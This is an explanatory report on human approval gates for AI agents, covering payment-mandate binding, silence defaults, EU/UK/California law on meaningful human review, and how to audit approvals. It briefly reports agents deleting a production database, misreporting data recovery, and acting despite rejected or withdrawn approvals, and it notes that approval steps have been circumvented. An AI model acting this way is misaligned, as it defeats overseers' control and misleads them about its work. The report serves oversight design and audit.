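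The most reliable way to close the other routes is to give the agent no password or key for the final action. AWS describes one arrangement in which the approval application holds the credentials and resumes the paused work on the reviewer's behalf. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes a separate program that keeps the keys in secure hardware, so the agent can request an action but can't sign in to the service itself. Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

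Ganesan cites an analysis that found that 53% of 5,205 open-source programs connecting agents to tools relied on fixed keys or tokens. Any person or agent that holds such a token can use it, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did.

Next, the gate has to lock in the exact action before anyone reviews it. Cloudflare's software records the tool's name and all the details of the call, then pauses before the tool runs. For an email, those details should include the text, the recipients and the contents of any attachment. If the gate stored only the filename `report.csv`, the file could change between approval and sending.

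An ordinary program should then write the approval screen from the stored action. If the agent wrote it, the approver would be relying on the agent's description of the action, which could be as wrong as what Replit's agent told Lemkin about recovering his data. OpenClaw's approval window shows the exact command and the folder and computer where it will run. An exact command can be hard to understand, so the program should also look up and show what the command refers to, such as the customer behind an account number.

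The gate also has to check who is answering and whether that person may approve this action. In Cloudflare's sample code for developers, the "Approve" button sends the name "admin" no matter who clicks it, and the list of pending expenses shows every amount as 0. These values are placeholders, and a comment in the code explains where the real amount would come from. If a developer forgot to replace them, approvers would see a list of $0 expenses, and the log would credit every decision to "admin".

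An approval should cover only the stored action, expire after a set time and work only once. Approvals should expire because circumstances change. For example, if an invoice is due at nine, a colleague may have paid it by noon. They should work only once because software often retries after a network error, and with a reusable approval it could pay the same invoice twice.

Finally, the software carries out the stored action. It should not prompt the model to proceed, because the model would then write a new call that might differ from the approved one. Cloudflare's software avoids this by running the same code again, taking the results of earlier calls from a log and executing the approved call. The gate then records what happened, including refusals. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a tamper-evident receipt that links the action, its context, the decision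 and the outcome.

A gate needs security testing like any other lock, because researchers have circumvented approval steps, as Errico notes.

### One payment, step by step

Banks had to tie approvals to exact actions before AI agents existed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) applies when a bank must verify a payer's identity for an online payment. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the verification must produce a code specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code, which the bank may accept only once. The bank must also protect the payment details shown to the payer against tampering.

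Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies the same idea to purchases by agents. It uses mandates, which are signed digital statements of what a user has authorised, and hashes, which are short codes computed from data. In practice, any change to the data produces a different hash.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy a certain chair, which costs €240 with delivery, and stays at the desk to approve the purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the payment would go like this:

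1. The agent puts the chair in the shop's basket. The shop returns a signed checkout that lists one chair for €240.
2. The agent drafts two mandates, one for the shop and one for the payment companies, and sends them to the approval screen. AP2 forbids the use of a language model in running this screen.
3. The screen shows the shop, the chair and the price. The manager checks them and confirms with a fingerprint.
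4. The screen's software signs both mandates. Each contains the hash of the shop's checkout.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the manager's digital wallet. The wallet verifies it and only then issues a payment token, which is limited to this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the other mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with its own basket, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout before taking the €240.
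7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, each containing the hash of the mandate it answers.

If the agent switched to a €310 chair after step 4, the new checkout would have a different hash. The shop would have to reject the mandate, and the agent would need the manager's approval again. Under the EU rule, the bank's code would also become invalid, because the amount changed. If the agent instead switched to a different €240 chair from the same shop, the code would still be valid, because the rule covers only the amount and the payee. The shop would still detect this switch, because AP2's hash covers the whole checkout.

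These checks ensure that the manager and the shop agreed to the same purchase, but not that it was a sensible one. If the agent chose the wrong chair and the manager didn't notice, the purchase would still pass every check.

AP2 also leaves some choices to the companies that use it. An expiry time is optional, so a company that wants approvals to lapse has to set one. One company can play every role, so it can run both the agent and the approval screen. In one variant in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the software signs the mandates with the agent provider's key instead of the manager's. The shop can then be sure that nobody has altered the mandate, but it has to trust the provider's claim that the manager approved it.

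### One action, a batch, a plan or a session

The manager approved a single purchase. Approving more at once saves time but leaves more for the agent to decide, as with the retailer's refunds.

| What the supervisor approves | What that settles | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of $40 | The customer and the amount | Whether it makes sense alongside all the other refunds |
| A batch of 300 refunds | Every customer and amount on the list | Whether the supervisor has read the list |
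| A plan to refund late deliveries, up to $50 each | The purpose and the limit | Which customers get money, how much, and whether the agent keeps to the plan |
| A session in which the agent needn't ask until 5 p.m. | Which agent may act, and for how long | Almost everything it does in that time |

Even when a person approves each action separately, the combined effect of those actions can go unreviewed. Errico points out that an agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, yet cause a data leak by doing one after the other. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that limits on the combined effect of many actions are still one of the main gaps in controlling agents. For refunds, the gate could keep a running total and require the supervisor's approval again at $2,000, but totals are much harder to define for information than for money.

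The main danger with a batch is that the list changes after approval. The EU rule ties the payer's code for a batch to the total amount and the payees. According to the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, this means every payee, even in a file of thousands, and adding, removing or changing one invalidates the code.

Read literally, though, the rule does not tie each amount to its payee. If two customers were due $40 each and the agent changed their refunds to $75 and $5, the total and the names would stay the same. A gate for an agent's batches should therefore compute its hash from the full list of payees, each with its amount.

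The payer doesn't have to read the list, either. EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* interprets the duty to make the payer aware of the payee as a duty to let the payer check the list "should the payer wish to do so". That seems reasonable for a payroll clerk who prepared the list, but it protects the payer much less when an agent prepared it and nobody else has seen it.

A plan can work as a gate if software can check each action against it. AP2 has a second mode for users who won't be there when the agent buys. The user signs a set of limits, such as approved shops, approved items and a maximum spend. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and software at the shop and the payment companies checks the purchase against those limits.

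In one of AP2's examples, the user asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. These limits cover nearly everything the user cares about. In another, the user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number of tickets and the price, but somebody has to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of acceptable tickets. If the shop is unsure whether it can meet the request, it can require the user to come back and confirm.

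AP2 recommends that such limits expire as soon as the task allows, and in its sample they last one hour. It also forbids the agent from reusing the limits for another purchase unless the first attempt failed. Because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, the wallet should enforce this rule too.

The plan "Refund customers whose parcels arrived late" can work the same way if the software can look up delivery dates. No program can tell whether a refund follows a plan such as "treat loyal customers generously", so approving that plan only gives the model an instruction, with the same weakness as Yue's.

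Approving a whole session gives a person the least control over what the agent does. OpenClaw has a session setting that, according to its documentation, "skips approvals by design". This can be reasonable when the agent works on copies and can't reach anything outside. SaaStr, Lemkin's own site, complained that Replit had no planning-only mode, so users had to discuss even ideas where the agent could destroy things. Masad promised such a mode after the deletion.

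European payment law also allows standing approvals, some broader than others. Once a payer has confirmed a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, the bank may process the later ones without a new code. The payee and amount are already approved, so the only open question is whether each payment is still due. The bank may also skip the code for anyone on the payer's list of trusted payees, and then the amount isn't fixed either. Banks using this exemption must still monitor payments for fraud. A company that lets an agent pay trusted suppliers would need a similar safeguard, such as a monthly limit for each supplier.

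### When nobody answers

A gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers before the deadline. If silence counts as approval, as with the retailer's refunds, the approver can only veto.

The cost of that rule is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the chance that the approver answers in time, and *c* the chance that an approver who answers refuses a harmful action. If silence means no, a harmful action goes ahead only when the approver answers and wrongly approves it:

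*a*(1 − *c*)

If silence means yes, it goes ahead unless the approver both answers and refuses:

1 − *ac*

If unanswered requests count as approved rather than refused, the share of harmful actions that go ahead rises by exactly 1 − *a*, the share of requests that nobody answers in time. Suppose the approver refuses half of the harmful actions they look at. On a weekday, when they answer 90% of requests in time, 45% of harmful actions go ahead if unanswered requests are refused and 55% if they are approved. At the weekend, when they answer only 20%, the figures are 10% and 90%.

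If silence means no, though, at least 80% of harmless actions would also miss the deadline at the weekend. A company may prefer to let small refunds go ahead by default, but it should then call the arrangement a veto. A longer deadline would raise *a* and reduce the difference, but under a default of yes, any request still unanswered at the deadline would go ahead.

Whether a gate requires approval may depend on a single line of code. Cloudflare's basic sample waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense, then processes it without checking that an approval came back. A separate sample on timeouts includes the check and stops if there was no approval. This implies that the wait can end without an approval and let the program continue. If so, a developer who copied only the first sample would have built a gate that lets the expense through after seven days unless someone stops it.

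Silence can also have more than one cause, and the software may treat each differently. In OpenClaw, a request that nobody answers in time counts as a refusal. A separate setting controls what happens when the software needs approval but can't reach a screen to ask for it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software blocks the command by default, but the owner can change the setting to allow everything. The software would then block a command if the approver ignored the request, but run it if the approver's screen had lost its connection.

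## When a person's part counts as a real decision

Even if a gate holds a payment until someone clicks "Approve" and logs who clicked, that person may not have decided anything. This matters legally because European law and some American state laws give people extra protection against decisions that software makes alone. A company that wants to avoid the resulting duties has to show that its employee's click was more than a formality.

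### What it takes to be in control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. **Tracking** requires the system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. **Tracing** requires at least one person who designed or operates the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

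The clerk in the earlier example has two hours to approve 600 invoice payments and sees only the payee and the amount. The company's main reason for paying an invoice is that it owes the money. A fake invoice would look the same on the clerk's screen, so the clerk would still approve it, and the payment would fail to track that reason. The clerk would probably still notice an absurd amount, so the tracking is partial. Tracing fails if it has to end with the clerk, who doesn't know how the agent matches invoices to suppliers. It might succeed with the manager who set up the process, if the manager knows the agent's weaknesses.

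Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Software that compared every invoice with an order and a delivery note could track the company's reasons better than this clerk does, even if nobody approved the payments. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a system in this sense without operating it directly. Deciding which reasons are relevant is difficult, because the theory doesn't settle whose reasons the software should follow. The company may care most about paying on time, while a supplier cares about being paid the right amount.

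Sarah Sterz and co-authors start from the individual overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They propose four conditions, which give a more detailed verdict on the clerk:

- **Causal power.** The clerk has this if a refusal really stops the payment.
- **Knowledge of the situation.** The clerk lacks this, because the screen omits the invoice.
- **Self-control.** Overseers must be able to act on their own judgement. That is doubtful after several hundred clicks at 12 seconds each.
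- **Fitting intentions.** A clerk whose bonus depends on clearing the queue probably intends to clear the queue.

The clerk clearly meets only the first condition. Adding the invoice to the screen would meet the second, but a clerk who still has 12 seconds and the same bonus might never open it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the power to take it. But they measure the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The legal tests mostly concern whether a person decided, so a company can pass them with reviewers who catch very little. For example, a clerk who studied a good forgery and paid it would have made a real decision with a bad result.

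### Two arrangements in one article

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 14, which describes that oversight, includes both a right to veto and a duty to approve.

Under paragraph 4, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The paragraph doesn't require a company to hold every output for approval, so a system that acts until somebody presses "stop" can also comply. In practice, the minimum is a right to veto, and it may only be a power to reverse the result when an output takes effect at once.

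Paragraph 5 is stricter. It covers remote biometric identification, such as camera software that picks a face out of a crowd. The organisation using the software may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a football club's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans and nobody reviews the match, the club has to let the visitor in.

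The word "separately" matters a good deal. If two reviewers each wrongly confirm 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 36% of them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and copies it, the figure stays at 60%. EU or national law can also drop the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. These are the fields where a false match can do the most damage.

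None of this applies yet, because a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and border management, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products. A system already in service before its date will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though it is unclear how this rule applies to public authorities. An employer that installs a hiring agent in 2026 and does not significantly change its design may therefore be exempt from Article 14 for years.

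*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a company that complies with Article 14 of the AI Act may still have made an automated decision under data-protection law. The Act regulates how companies design a system and staff its oversight, but a reviewer whom the company has trained, given authority and warned about automation bias can still approve a particular case without properly considering it.

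### "Solely automated" decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts some automated decisions about individuals. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks the article's main rule into four conditions: there is a decision, it rests solely on processing of personal data, that processing is automated, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Fully automated credit scoring and online recruitment are typical examples. Companies may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

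Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but under European regulators' guidelines, a company cannot avoid the rule just by having a person click to approve a decision. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), Metikoš's Dutch commentary on the Uber rulings, explains that the guidelines require more than symbolic involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. How far Article 22 applies to decisions based largely, but not entirely, on software remains debatable.

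A case about Schufa, a German credit agency, also made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions. Schufa calculates a score and a bank then decides whether to lend, so Schufa could argue that it made no decision. Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, answered this argument in March 2023, as Biber describes in *Between Humans and Machines* (2024). Pikamäe reasoned that if the bank "draws strongly" on the score, the bank's own step is a formality and the score is itself the automated decision. The court took the same view that December.

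The same reasoning applies when an agent recommends refusing a loan and the clerk who reviews its recommendations almost always agrees, although a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself prove that the clerk's part is a formality.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), companies may now make most such decisions if they tell the person about them and let the person respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain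 for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, proposed criteria for meaningful involvement in March. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
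- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do all this for every decision about a person, before the company applies it, so spot checks aren't enough. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. These criteria could still change, because the guidance was still a draft in June. The consultation closed on 29 May, as Leiu notes in *Automated decision-making* (2026). The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

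A right to veto does badly by these criteria, because a proposed decision can take effect when the veto period ends even if the supervisor never read it. A supervisor who reads the decision and lets it stand may have been meaningfully involved. Approving a plan for a whole batch also fails, because the approval comes before anyone has considered a particular person.

Under the draft, however, a person can also make a decision by setting a fixed rule. If a business decides which payment cards it accepts and software applies that choice, the ICO regards the decision as the human's. A manager who orders a refund for every parcel more than five days late has arguably decided each refund in advance. But if the manager tells the agent to refund "trustworthy" customers, the agent has to evaluate people, so the decisions are the agent's.

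Most of what agents do falls outside these rules. Deleting a database isn't a decision about a person, and a $40 refund will rarely have a significant effect on anyone. The law firm Knights expects the rules to cover agents that make significant decisions about customers unless a person is meaningfully involved. The ICO gives freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud as a possible example of a significant decision. Reviewing the freeze afterward doesn't make it a human decision, but a British bank can still freeze the account at once if it provides the safeguards.

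### Two Californian definitions

California's privacy regulator has a rule that resembles the British test. It covers automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment, and applies to businesses from January 2027. A 2024 state health-insurance law, SB 1120 (the Physicians Make Decisions Act), goes further and bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity.

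| | UK draft guidance | California privacy regulations | California insurance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Someone trained in the system's logic, limits and risks | Someone who knows how to interpret and use the output | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues |
| What must they consider? | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
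| What can they do? | Change the decision before it applies | Make or change the decision | Decide whether the care is medically necessary |
| What if nobody does this? | The decision is solely automated and usually needs safeguards | Duties to give notice, access and, with exceptions, an opt-out apply | The insurer may not deny the care on those grounds |

Under the privacy regulations and the British draft, the reviewer's part in a decision determines which of two sets of duties applies. The insurance law allows only a professional to make the decision, so an insurer can't replace the physician by providing a notice and an appeals form.

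SB 1120 also lets software approve care without a clinician, since an approval rarely harms the patient, but requires a clinician for a denial, which could. Designers of other agents could copy this. A retailer's agent might pay ordinary refunds by itself but need a person's approval to refuse one, although the retailer would then lose money on invalid claims.

A licence alone doesn't ensure a careful review. A physician who signs denials without opening the files meets the requirement in the first row of the table but violates the one in the second, and a patient who receives the letter can't easily tell whether the physician read the file. To find out, someone would have to inspect how the insurer's reviewers work.

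### Recruiters who thought they were deciding

The ICO compared what employers believed about their reviewers with what those reviewers did. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers and Partners. Most thought their recruitment software only supported decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and manually chose who went through to the next stage.

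The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on candidates' scores when there were many applications, and that managers often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In the ICO's example, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one.

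So when one manager uses one tool, the decision about a successful candidate can count as human and the decision about a rejected candidate as automated. A company therefore can't answer "is there a human in the loop?" once for the whole system. The people the software scores badly are the most likely to go without a real review, and they have the most reason to want one.

The findings are qualitative. The ICO concluded that many employers were "likely" relying on solely automated decisions, but a sample of 30 employers can't show how common the practice is across the economy. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals reported automating rejections entirely. This supports the ICO's general conclusion, but those respondents knew that software was rejecting candidates, while most employers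 in the ICO's study thought it wasn't.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Dutch courts examined a more elaborate review at Uber, which had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its software flagged suspicious patterns, such as repeated cancellations within a short time, and a specialist team then investigated. Internal rules required the team to consider facts beyond the software's output, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. On paper, this duty to approve was stricter than what most companies promise.

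According to the law firm De Clercq, the Amsterdam district court relied on Uber's explanation and found "meaningful human intervention".

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that its Kraków team's part was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as Biber quotes the judgment. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber didn't explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. The messages ending their work gave no details of what the drivers had supposedly done.

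The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before the deactivation and had told him what conduct led to it, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

Published summaries of the ruling disagree. Fountain Court Chambers' summary, whose author advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court rejected Uber's reliance on "humans in the loop" and doesn't mention the fourth driver. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports the "symbolic act" finding but also says that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. The latter fits the district court's judgment, so the summary may have confused the two judgments. BDK Advokati's account, which covers each driver separately, is more reliable. It matches Metikoš's commentary, which cites the paragraph where the court refused one driver's request for information.

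The two courts differed mainly in what they accepted as evidence. The district court relied on a description of the procedure, while the Court of Appeal looked for signs that staff had followed it in these cases. The appeal court did not find that the Kraków team had done nothing, so a company whose staff review every case carefully but keep no record of it could lose in the same way. Evidence other than an interview can also be used. In one of the ICO's examples, a personnel manager reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness, and that review is enough.

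The drivers went back to court that October because Uber still hadn't explained the automated part of its decisions. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that Uber had given further information only about the human review and again argued that the decisions weren't automated. The district court rejected this and held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

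In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, Uber deactivated drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The 2023 judgment concerned people who did too little, but here the authority found no human intervention at all. It also treated a temporary suspension as a decision in its own right, because a suspended driver can't earn.

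Uber disputes this. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company plans to appeal and says its policies include human review. In Euronext's copy of the story, Uber also says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

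### What a company gains by claiming a human

Under all these tests, a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the special rules on automated decisions, so the rights that come with those rules do not apply. The ICO tells employers they can either involve a person in every decision or apply the safeguards. But an employer could also claim that a person was involved while providing neither meaningful involvement nor the safeguards. Critics cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* fear that the new British rules encourage token reviewers.

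Employers can be strongly tempted to have a recruiter approve an agent's rejections without reading the applications. A hypothetical employer rejects 10,000 applicants a year on an agent's advice. Reading each application properly would take three minutes, or 500 hours in all. If the employer instead disclosed that the rejections were automated, and 2% of applicants asked for a ten-minute human review, the reviews would take about 33 hours, plus the time to write the notices. A recruiter who clicked "Reject" every five seconds would finish in about 14 hours.

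Under the British rules, faking human review saves this employer only about 19 hours and some paperwork compared with admitting the automation. A European employer that can't rely on a contract, a law or the applicants' consent can't admit the automation and carry on. It must either spend the 500 hours or stop using the agent this way, so faking the review saves it 486 hours. The stricter rule protects people better when regulators enforce it, but it also gives employers more reason to fake the review. More applicants might ask for a review than the example assumes, which would make admitting the automation less attractive in Britain.

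*Automation Bias in the AI Act* observes that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human made a decision, which makes enforcement difficult. A rejected applicant can't see whether a recruiter read the form. The Uber drivers needed a union, two rounds of litigation and a court willing to make the company produce evidence. A false claim that a human decided may also break advertising law, but that may not help a rejected applicant, who is unlikely to have bought anything.

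The AI Act creates a similar incentive, because a system used in a listed field can avoid the high-risk category if it performs only a "preparatory task" for a human decision. Draft guidance from the European Commission in May 2026 would narrow this exception. According to Mayer Brown's summary, pointing a person to relevant data could count as preparation, but a specific recommendation or evaluation would make the system's role decisive. A hiring agent that displayed "Recommend: reject" beside the button would therefore remain high-risk even if a person clicked it.

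People can lose the right to an explanation when the human involvement in a decision is real. In the Uber case, the Court of Appeal limited the GDPR's right to an explanation of the software's logic to solely automated decisions, so the three drivers whom nobody had interviewed won that explanation and the fourth, who had been interviewed, did not. Metikoš criticises this result because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data-protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such an explanation although the decision was not fully automated.

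Extending the right in this way would also remove one reason to add a reviewer in name only. The final AI Act, adopted a year after Metikoš wrote, partly does this. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision based on the output of most listed high-risk systems can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person made the decision, so an organisation can't remove it by having a clerk approve the output.

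## Checking human review from the inside: records, timing and planted errors

Uber lost in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal because it could describe its review procedure but couldn't show that staff had followed it for three of the drivers. An auditor, regulator or business customer with access to a system can ask for better evidence than a description. They should first check whether the software waits for a reviewer's answer before it acts.

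### Test the gate first

The auditor needs a test account with the same settings as the live one, and an action with a real but harmless external effect, such as an email to the auditor's own address. The auditor has the agent propose this email three times, then approves one request, refuses another and leaves the last unanswered until well after its deadline. Only the approved email should arrive. The auditor checks the mailbox rather than the approval screen, because the screen can display "Rejected" next to an email that the software has already sent.

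Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, ran a similar test on public workflows built with n8n, a tool for linking software steps together. They ran each workflow on the same content, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and intercepted its requests to outside services. The rejected action went ahead in 4 of the 59 workflows they could compare. Three never checked the reviewer's answer before replying to a customer, queuing a video or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path but set the status to "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so an auditor who checked only that the design included one would have passed them.

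The test also needs the approved email, because a gate that blocked everything would pass a test made up only of refusals. Deng and colleagues found a fault in CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, that made the software record an approval after certain pauses but never carry out the action. It lost 336 of 672 approved actions this way, while blocking all 672 refused ones. This is safer than carrying out refused actions, but staff whose approved actions often don't happen have a reason to look for a way around the gate.

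The auditor should also test how the agent responds when circumstances change after an approval, and when the user withdraws an approval. Another toolkit, Agno, failed both tests in a simulated bank. The user had approved one transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account, and Agno made it even though another payment had since used up the money. Agno also made a transfer after the user had withdrawn approval in a new message, because it acted on the old approval before reading the message.

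When a request goes unanswered, an agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes. Errico's specification requires vendors to support denial when the customer's policy service doesn't respond in time, but only as an option, so the auditor has to check which option the live account uses.

One email sent without approval disproves the claim that the software always waits for approval. A test that finds no such email is weaker evidence, because it covers only the routes and settings the auditor tried, and those change. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard statement of what a bank's agent may do and how well the bank has tested it. In the paper's examples, the statement expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools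 or controls change materially. The result of testing an approval gate should probably expire on the same terms.

### What an approval record must contain

An **approval record** is a stored account of who approved which exact action, when, and what the software then carried out. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent's action by its operation, target and details, the chain of people and agents behind it, the limits they set, the time, and the origin of the information that prompted it. To judge the human review as well, an auditor needs a record of:

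- the exact action, including the contents of any attachment
- whose task it was, what limits that person set, and why this reviewer had authority to approve
- what the reviewer's screen displayed, including any recommendation, and which version of the agent produced it
- the answer, whether that was an approval, a refusal, an edit or silence, with both versions of an edited request
- when the request arrived, when the reviewer opened it, when they answered, and when the action ran or expired
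- the result, as reported by the system that received the action

Companies' records of human review often omit what the reviewer saw on screen. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show, six months later, what a clinician saw before overriding an AI recommendation. One reply pointed out that nobody can reconstruct afterwards what was on the screen or whether there was still time to intervene. The software has to save both at the moment of the decision.

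To find payments that bypassed human approval, an auditor should start from the bank statement rather than the approval log, because the log may have no record of them. Each payment on the statement should match one earlier approval with the same payee and amount. The auditor can then look for approvals that led to no payment or to two.

Some systems add a digital signature, a code that software computes from the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that a particular key was used to approve this exact action and that nobody has altered the record since. It doesn't prove that the named reviewer used the key, since a colleague may have borrowed an unlocked laptop or the software may sign automatically. It also doesn't prove that the reviewer read the request, understood it or felt free to refuse. Errico treats human approvers as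 only "partially trusted" because someone may deceive or pressure them into giving a valid approval.

Signatures are also of limited use if the company under audit holds all the keys, because it could omit embarrassing records or sign new ones later. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call, such as a bank, sign a receipt with its own key. The receipt would contain a code for the agent, the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what the agent sent and received. The service would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, then publish it in a log that nobody can edit undetected. With the owner's help, an auditor could look for receipts with no matching approval.

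Such a receipt would prove that the bank received an order, but not that a person approved it. A missing receipt would prove little, because the bank might not issue them, and Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to. A dishonest service could also collude with the agent's operator. For payments, an ordinary bank statement already provides much of the same evidence.

### What approval rates and times can show

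Suppose three reviewers each answer 1,000 requests and approve 970 of them:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests received | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| Skims requests from a much worse agent | 300 | 30 | 0 | 270 |

All three have an approval rate of 97%, the same as Claude Code's users. The log doesn't show how many requests should have been refused, so a reader can't use it to tell the three apart.

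In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) suggests comparing how often people overrule a machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. If 5% of an agent's proposals are wrong, a reviewer who refuses only 3% of proposals must have approved at least two of every five wrong ones. An auditor can estimate the error rate by having an expert check a random sample of requests against the original documents, without seeing the first reviewer's answers. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend specifically auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine, and requiring a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If only refusals need a written reason, approving is always less work.

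Review times are most informative when they are very short. If opening and reading an invoice takes 45 seconds, a 12-second approval is good evidence that the clerk didn't read it. But a clerk who takes ten minutes may have spent most of that time on something else. Averages are unreliable too, since a clerk who spends 2 seconds on half the invoices and 88 seconds on the rest also averages 45.

Elapsed time can rise while attention falls. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public projects. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in a reviewer's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in later ones, while comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. The researchers think the code spent more time waiting and less time being inspected. An auditor therefore needs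 to know when the reviewer opened each request. Similarly, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies separately measure the time from an agent's action to an automated alert, from the alert to a human review, and from the review to a fix.

The same reviewers' approval rate for agent-written code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise. Better code from the agents might explain it, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They lean towards the explanation that reviewers checked less carefully, because those who became more approving also tended to comment less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

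Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, found no steady decline in word variety, technical detail or constructive suggestions in these reviewers' comments. An auditor can't conclude from equally specific comments that reviewers are still checking as carefully as before.

Differences between reviewers' refusal rates are useful if the company assigns requests at random. Suppose the team refuses 3% of requests and one reviewer has refused none. After 50 requests, that would happen by chance about 22% of the time. After 500, the probability is about one in four million, and the auditor should look at that reviewer's approvals. If senior staff get the difficult cases, though, a large difference may be innocent.

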